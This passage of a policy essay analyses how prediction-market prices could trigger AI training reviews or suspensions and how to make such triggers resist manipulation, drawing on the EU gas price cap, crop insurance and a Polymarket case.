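| Up | Down | Supply shrank, perhaps because of power shortages or export limits |
| Down | Up | More or better chips arrived |
| Down | Down | Demand fell |

There are estimates of the total amount of compute, but its value is hard to estimate. Bandi calculates that the chips installed by the end of 2025 provide services worth between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion a year, or 1.4% to 4.0% of US GDP. Even at the lower figure, which is about $36 billion a month, the $21.9 million position in the example equals roughly 0.06% of one month's services. If a trader that size could distort the price, it is a weak basis for judging the whole industry.

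For a rule about one dangerous model, training compute is a more direct measure than rents or the national total, because it counts the operations that went into that model. The original version of New York's RAISE Act set thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs, so whether it covered a training run could depend on the price of compute. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated maximum, 10²⁶ operations take 69 million GPU-hours. At $3.00 an hour, that training run costs $208 million and the law applies, but if the price is below about $1.44 an hour, the same run on the same chips costs less than $100 million and falls outside the law.

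Measures of quantity, such as compute used or chips installed, have their own weaknesses. Regulators may depend on developers to report honestly how much compute they have used. A count of installed chips doesn't show whether a company is training a new model or answering customers' questions, and better algorithms can make a fixed compute threshold too high. Chip counts also describe the present, whereas a futures price reflects expectations for up to three years ahead. But traders can't change a chip count by overpaying to rent chips for a day, as they might change a price.

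## How would a price trigger have to be built to resist manipulation?

Governments already use futures prices to decide when to intervene in a market and how much to pay on insurance claims. The designers of these rules had to choose which price to use and how long to measure it, as the designers of an AI policy trigger would.

### A gas price cap that never took effect

After European gas prices reached record levels in August 2022, the European Commission (2022) proposed in November an automatic ceiling of €275 per megawatt-hour on the main gas futures contract. The ceiling would take effect only if the price stayed above €275 for two weeks and exceeded the price of liquefied natural gas by more than €58 for 10 trading days, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). But the price had been above €275 only from August 22 to 29, as Kyiv Post pointed out, so the ceiling would not have taken effect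 even then. Spain's energy minister said it "appears to be designed to never be used" (DW's *Plan to cap gas price in EU slammed as ‘joke’ by ministers*).

EU governments agreed on a lower and faster trigger that December. It required the next month's contract to settle above €180, and €35 above a reference price, for three working days. The reference price was an average based mainly on liquefied gas prices. If the trigger had been met, exchanges would have had to refuse orders more than €35 above the reference price, although the limit could never fall below €180. The Commission could suspend the cap if it threatened gas supplies or financial stability.

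Prices never met the cap's conditions, and it expired on January 31, 2025, according to *31 January 2025 marks the final day of the Market Correction Mechanism* (2025) by ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. Argus Media (2026) notes that the cap arrived after the worst of the crisis, when prices were already much lower. Even in a new energy crisis, the gas price did not pass €100 until October 28, 2026 (Euronews, *European gas price crosses €100 for first time since 2022 crisis*, 2026).

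*Effects Assessment of the impact of the market correction mechanism* (2023), by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, found no measurable effects on prices, trading volume or liquidity. It warned that this reflected low gas prices, and that traders might react once they expected the cap to take effect. ACER's *Market Correction Mechanism Effects Assessment Report* (2023) also found no significant effect. One risk it listed was a possible "magnetic effect", in which prices rise faster as they approach the trigger because traders expect it to go off.

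Exchanges were already preparing for traders to avoid the cap. ICE began listing the same gas contracts in London, where the cap didn't apply, five days after the trigger came into force, and the German exchange EEX pointed customers to a trading venue that the rule didn't cover. ESMA expected trading to move there quickly if the price got close to the limit. Traders would have less reason to leave a market whose price triggered an AI safety review, because the trigger wouldn't stop them from trading at the price they wanted.

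The gas cap is weak evidence about manipulation because the price was more than €100 away from the trigger for most of the time the rule was in force, so nobody had much reason to try to push it across.

### A month of corn prices

American farmers can buy federally subsidised insurance against a fall in revenue, with guarantees that depend on each year's futures prices. For corn in most of the Midwest, the insurer averages the daily settlement prices of the December futures contract during February. If the average is $4.60 a bushel, a farmer who normally grows 180 bushels an acre and insures 80% of that gets a guarantee of about $662 an acre.

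In October the insurer averages the December contract's price again to value the harvest. If the farmer harvests 150 bushels an acre and the October average is $4.00, the crop is valued at $600 an acre and the policy pays $62 an acre. Under the standard policy, the guarantee rises if the October average is higher than February's.

To raise the February average by 10 cents, someone would have to keep the price 10 cents too high on all of the roughly 19 trading days, or push it $1.90 too high on one of them. The exchange's daily limit on price changes, roughly 30 cents for corn in 2025, prevents the one-day push. Both averaging periods also end before December, when sellers have to deliver corn under the contract and a squeeze like Ferruzzi's would have the most effect.

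Each person who depends on the corn price also has only a small stake in it. A 10-cent increase would add $28,800 to the revenue guarantee of a farmer with 2,000 acres, who would benefit only if revenue fell below the guarantee. Moving the world's main corn market would cost far more than that. An AI trigger would reverse this, because a few companies would have huge stakes in the price of a small market.

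A monthly average also ignores whatever happens after the month ends. If corn prices collapse in March, farmers keep the February guarantee. Missing recent news does little harm in insurance people buy once a year, but it could matter a great deal for a training run already in progress.

### The bet on Polymarket's own price

On September 6, 2024, Polymarket users could bet on which presidential candidate would be the favourite on Polymarket that afternoon. The side market compared Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's prices in the main election market every minute from noon to 3 p.m. The candidate with the higher price in more of those minutes won. Struct's *Favorite to win on Polymarket this Friday* records 871 traders and $8 million of volume.

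*A Failed Attempt at Market Manipulation* (Sethi 2024) describes a burst of large bets on Harris and against Trump in the main market, including about $2.5 million from one trader. In the side market, contracts on Harris rose from about three cents to more than 20 cents around noon. One trader had spent just over $11,000 on about 140,000 of these contracts and would have gained roughly $130,000 if they had paid out. They paid nothing because Trump stayed ahead for most of the three hours.

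Traders accused wealthy bettors of pushing the main market to "steal a pot of $4 million", according to Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?*. Sethi agrees that it was attempted manipulation, while Protos hedges with "if there were indeed such traders". Neither identifies the people behind the accounts or proves that the big bettors in the main market held the side contracts. Still, the timing fits the accusation well, and it is hard to think of another reason to spend so much in those hours.

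The failed attempt cost the traders little. Sethi estimates that they lost a few thousand dollars, since they could sell most of what they had bought in the main market. Protos found a loss of more than $52,000 on the largest trader's profile, though that figure may include other bets. Even the higher figure is about 2% of the $2.5 million.

Counting minutes made a short spike useless, but a narrow lead could still decide the result if it lasted long enough. Harris could have won by being a tenth of a cent ahead for 91 minutes, even if she had been ten cents behind for the other 89. A later side market, on the favourite the day before the election, instead averaged each candidate's price over 12 hours (Orrery's *Favorite to win on Polymarket day before election?*), so a narrow lead for half that time would no longer have been enough.

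Polymarket kept listing such bets. InGame counted at least nine, including one tied to the price of a contract on Jesus returning that year. Sethi noted that most traders in that market knew the chance was zero and were only trying to outguess one another. Because a price trigger would tie a policy decision to the price, it would give people a similar reason to trade on where the price will go rather than on the event.

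### What it would cost to hold a price

The earlier rule suspends the largest training runs when a contract on a serious AI accident trades above 60 cents. Suppose the contract's fair price is 52 cents and a rival of the leading developer holds it at 62. Counter-traders sell 200,000 contracts a day at that price, spread evenly around the clock, and the rival has to buy them all. It overpays by 10 cents on each contract, so holding the price costs $20,000 a day, on top of the cost of first pushing it up.

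The table shows how this cost rises if the trigger uses an average price instead of the latest one, and how long the trigger takes to respond to genuine news that raises the fair price from 40 cents to 80.

| Averaging window | Cost of holding the price 10 cents too high | Delay after genuine news |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $833 | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | $20,000 | 12 hours |
| 5 days | $100,000 | 2.5 days |
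| 20 days | $400,000 | 10 days |
| 60 days | $1.2 million | 30 days |

A 20-day average takes longer to register less dramatic news. If the fair price rises from 40 cents to only 65, the average takes 16 days to reach 60.

These costs are tiny compared with what an AI company could lose. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The $400,000 needed to distort a 20-day average equals about three minutes of revenue. Suspending a training run would cost a company much less than its full revenue, because it could still sell its existing models. But a 30-day suspension that cost just 1% of revenue would still come to about $55 million, nearly 140 times as much as the manipulation.

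A developer that wants to avoid a suspension faces a similar calculation. If the fair price is 68 cents, it has to sell enough contracts to hold the price at 58 cents. With equally active counter-traders, this also costs $20,000 a day, but the developer has to keep paying for as long as the danger lasts. A full year would cost $7.3 million, still far less than one suspension would cost.

A rival needs to succeed only once, but it would lose more on its contracts. After 20 days it would hold 4 million contracts, worth 52 cents each if training continued. If the suspension cut the chance of an accident to 20%, those contracts would lose another $1.28 million in value. Counter-traders who saw the suspension coming would also sell more than 200,000 contracts a day. So $400,000 is a low estimate of what it would cost to trip this trigger, but a rival that expected to win even a small share of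 the developer's customers could afford several times as much.

A campaigner might accept a financial loss just to stop the training run. A trader who bet on Mitt Romney in 2012, possibly just to make him look more popular, lost about 17 times what it would cost to distort the 20-day average.

To make the manipulation cost $55 million, counter-traders would have to sell nearly 28 million contracts a day at the distorted price. None of the AI contracts described earlier trades anywhere near that much.

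This arithmetic also holds only if a manipulator has to trade, and a developer that can decide how the contract settles may not need to. Macey (2026) argues in *Different Markets* that exchanges and the CFTC should refuse to list contracts on narrow outcomes that market participants can influence or control. A regulator choosing a trigger should be at least as strict, which would exclude contracts on what an AI company announces.

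### How to measure the price

A long average gives much less protection if it uses only one price a day. Both the gas cap and crop insurance rely on daily settlement prices, which exchanges usually calculate from a short period near the close. If that period were an hour, a manipulator would have to hold the price for only 20 hours in 20 days. The cost would fall from $400,000 to about $17,000, plus the cost of pushing the price up again each day. Averaging throughout the day avoids this. Even a switch to a one-minute average made Polymarket's Bitcoin contracts much harder to manipulate.

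Quiet hours are still a weak point. In their study of those Bitcoin contracts, Dai and colleagues found that 56% of the periods they classified as manipulated were overnight, compared with 40% of normal periods, and 44% were at weekends, compared with 27%. A trigger could give more weight to hours with more trading, but a manipulator could then use wash trades to increase the weight of the hours when they distorted the price. Fixing the weights in advance, based on trading patterns in earlier months, would make this harder.

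Requiring the price to stay above a level for several days in a row makes a trigger harder to set off through manipulation but, unlike averaging, makes it easier to block. Suppose the contract has to close above 60 cents on 20 consecutive days, and its fair price is 68. The developer can restart the count by holding the price below 60 for one closing hour every 20 days. At $833 each time, preventing the trigger from firing for a year would cost the developer about $15,000, plus the cost of pushing the price down. The gas cap used a consecutive-day rule, but for only three days and in a far bigger market.

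A median, the middle value when the readings are put in order, treats both sides equally and ignores short spikes. But a manipulator has to hold the price for only a little over half the window, which in the example cuts the cost from $400,000 to about $200,000. With an average, a manipulator who can't afford the full 20 days could try a bigger push over fewer days. That saves money only if counter-traders don't sell much more when the price is further from the truth. If their sales double whenever the gap doubles, a 40-cent push for five days costs $1.6 million.

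### Making the market deeper

A regulator could ignore the price unless the market meets a minimum standard of liquidity. This addresses the cheapest attacks, in which a few thousand dollars move the price of a contract that hardly anyone trades. ACER favoured a similar approach for the gas cap, with the price at the main Dutch hub alone triggering the cap everywhere. That hub accounted for about 95% of gas derivatives trading in the EU, and ACER warned that a few traders could affect prices at most of the others.

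The measure of liquidity has to be hard to fake. Volume is a poor choice because traders can inflate it by trading with themselves, which is called wash trading. Open interest is better, and so is the cost of moving the price by five cents, if it is checked at random times so that nobody can post large offers just before each check and withdraw them afterwards.

A minimum liquidity requirement also gives people who don't want the trigger to go off another way to stop it. A firm with close ties to a developer could withdraw its offers to push the market below the minimum, so that the regulator ignores the price. Market makers could have the same effect without intending to, because they fear trading against insiders and are likely to withdraw just before a serious AI accident becomes public, when the warning would be most useful. A sensible rule would treat a sudden loss of liquidity as a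 reason to look at other evidence rather than as a sign of safety.

Position limits address the problem of one rich trader. Smart and colleagues note that Kalshi, soon after a court allowed it to list election contracts in 2024, announced that it could handle single trades of up to $100 million. In the example, a limit of 100,000 contracts per person would force the rival to find 40 people to hold its 4 million contracts, but it would also take at least 40 counter-traders to sell them. The limit therefore helps only if many honest traders are watching the market and the exchange can tell when several accounts belong to one person. It can also delay a real alarm, because someone who learns of a danger must stop buying at the limit even if the price is still far too low.

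The regulator could instead pay to make the market more liquid, for example by sponsoring an automated market maker that uses Hanson's scoring rule. With the liquidity setting *b* at $1 million, pushing the price from 52 to 62 cents has an expected cost to a manipulator of about $20,700. If counter-traders corrected the price once a day, distorting it for 20 days would cost about $413,000. To raise that to $55 million, the regulator would have to set *b* at about $134 million. It could then lose up to $93 million on a contract that opened at 50 cents, which is more than the developer would lose from a suspension.

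More liquidity also makes it harder for honest people to raise the alarm. With *b* at $1 million, an engineer who knew that a danger was real and had $50,000 to bet could raise the price only from 40 cents to about 43.

### Several exchanges and other evidence

If the trigger uses the median price from three exchanges, a manipulator has to distort two of them. If each costs $400,000 to distort, the total is $800,000. The contracts have to be worded identically, and the two extra exchanges add little protection if traders copy prices from one exchange to another. They make manipulation easier if both are much less liquid than the first. Using the median also delays a genuine alarm until a second exchange reacts.

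The EU's gas cap applied only when the European price was high and also well above a reference price. The second condition was included because the EU wanted to act when Europe was out of line with the rest of the world. Someone who pushed up only the European price would therefore have helped to meet both conditions. An AI trigger should usually do the opposite and ignore a price that has moved on only one exchange.

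A second indicator that isn't a price could protect against distortions that affect every exchange and against contracts that measure the wrong thing. Suitable indicators include safety test results, reports of serious incidents and the amount of compute used in training. The effect depends on whether the rule requires both indicators or just one. In the table, each indicator catches 90% of real dangers and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no danger, and their errors are unrelated.

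| Rule | To cause a false alarm, distort | To prevent a real alarm, distort | Real dangers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both indicators must cross | Both | Either one | 81% | 0.25% |
| Either indicator is enough | Either one | Both | 99% | 9.75% |

Requiring both a price move and a second indicator protects a developer from rivals who manipulate the price, but it also makes it easier for the developer to avoid setting off the trigger. If the second indicator is the developer's own test results, the developer effectively gets a veto. If either indicator is enough, a rival could set off the trigger by moving the price alone. A regulator could start a review when either indicator is met and impose an automatic suspension only when both are. The second indicator should come from someone with no stake in the outcome, such as a government testing institute.

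### A smaller prize for manipulators

The other way to discourage manipulation is to make it less rewarding. With a single trigger level at 60 cents, moving the average from 59.5 to 60.5 cents can decide whether a training run continues. A response that grows steadily between 50 and 70 cents removes the jump at 60 and also helps keep the price informative. The regulator might require more frequent tests at 50 cents, restrict the largest runs at 60 and suspend them at 70.

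In the example, a developer would still gain by pushing the price down. If the full response would cost it $55 million, each cent off the price saves it about $2.8 million. Pushing the price down by the first cent costs only $4,000 over 20 days if counter-traders trade in proportion to how far the price has been pushed. A gradual response also delays full protection when the danger is real, and imposes some restrictions on developers when there may be no danger.

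A trigger that forces a review instead of a suspension weakens the incentive to cause a false alarm. Suppose reviewers would wrongly suspend training in one case out of 50. If a suspension would bring a rival $55 million, forcing a review would be worth only about $1.1 million to it on average, which might not cover the cost of distorting the price. But reviews take staff time and delay the response to real alarms. If the trigger uses a 20-day average price and the hearing takes another 30 days, a real alarm could easily take more than a month to stop training.

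A forced review protects much less against a developer that keeps the price down. Reviewers can reject a false alarm, but no review takes place if the price never reaches the trigger. If the danger is real and a review would probably lead to a suspension, the developer gains nearly as much by preventing the review as by preventing the suspension. The simplest remedy is to hold reviews on a fixed schedule, say every three months, and let a high price bring the next one forward. A low price should never postpone or cancel one. Holding the price down could then delay a review by three months at most.

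### Different rules for regulators and developers

A regulator has to write its rule in advance, so it needs to choose a contract, an exchange and a method of calculation that will still make sense years later. The contract's deadline also matters. For example, a contract might pay if a serious accident happens by the end of December, and in January the chance of that might be 50%. If the danger stays constant and no accident happens, the chance falls to 29% by July because only half the time is left. A fixed trigger level would therefore become harder to reach even if safety hadn't improved. The gas cap avoided a fixed deadline by always using the next month's contract. An AI trigger could use whichever contract has about 12 months left, if exchanges keep listing them.

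A suspended company will probably challenge the decision and argue that the price was distorted. Proving otherwise could take years, as the DRW case showed. The law would work better if the regulator didn't have to prove that the price was fair. It could make a published average above the trigger level sufficient reason for a review, and require any suspension to rest on the evidence reviewers find. If the law allows automatic suspensions, it should give someone the power to lift them quickly, as the Commission could with the gas cap.

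The regulator also has to justify the trigger level. ACER found no technical reason to change the gas cap's thresholds, but noted that they came from political negotiations guided by August 2022 prices. Regulators have no comparable history of AI accidents to guide a choice between 40 and 60 cents. An expiry date would force legislators to review the level. The EU had to pass a second law to extend the gas cap (EU Monitor, *Regulation 2023/2920*, 2023), and later let the cap lapse.

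If a trigger rule is public, manipulators know exactly what to aim for. A developer that uses prices internally can keep the contracts and trigger levels secret, so rivals can't easily target them. It can also change them when few people are trading, and act within hours without a hearing. Its safety staff can compare the price with test results that no regulator has seen. The developer can therefore average the price over a shorter period and accept more false alarms, since a false alarm might only mean a few extra days of testing.

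The person most likely to interfere with a developer's internal trigger works for the company. An executive who wants to finish a training run doesn't need to move the market if he can raise the trigger level from 60 cents to 70. The developer could reduce this risk by giving a sealed copy of the rule to its board or an outside auditor and requiring their approval for any change. It would also have to avoid trading the contracts itself and ban its employees from trading them, because staff who know the trigger level could profit from it or push the price themselves. Even then, the price should only be able to add safeguards, because a company that could remove one when the price fell would have a new reason to push the price down.
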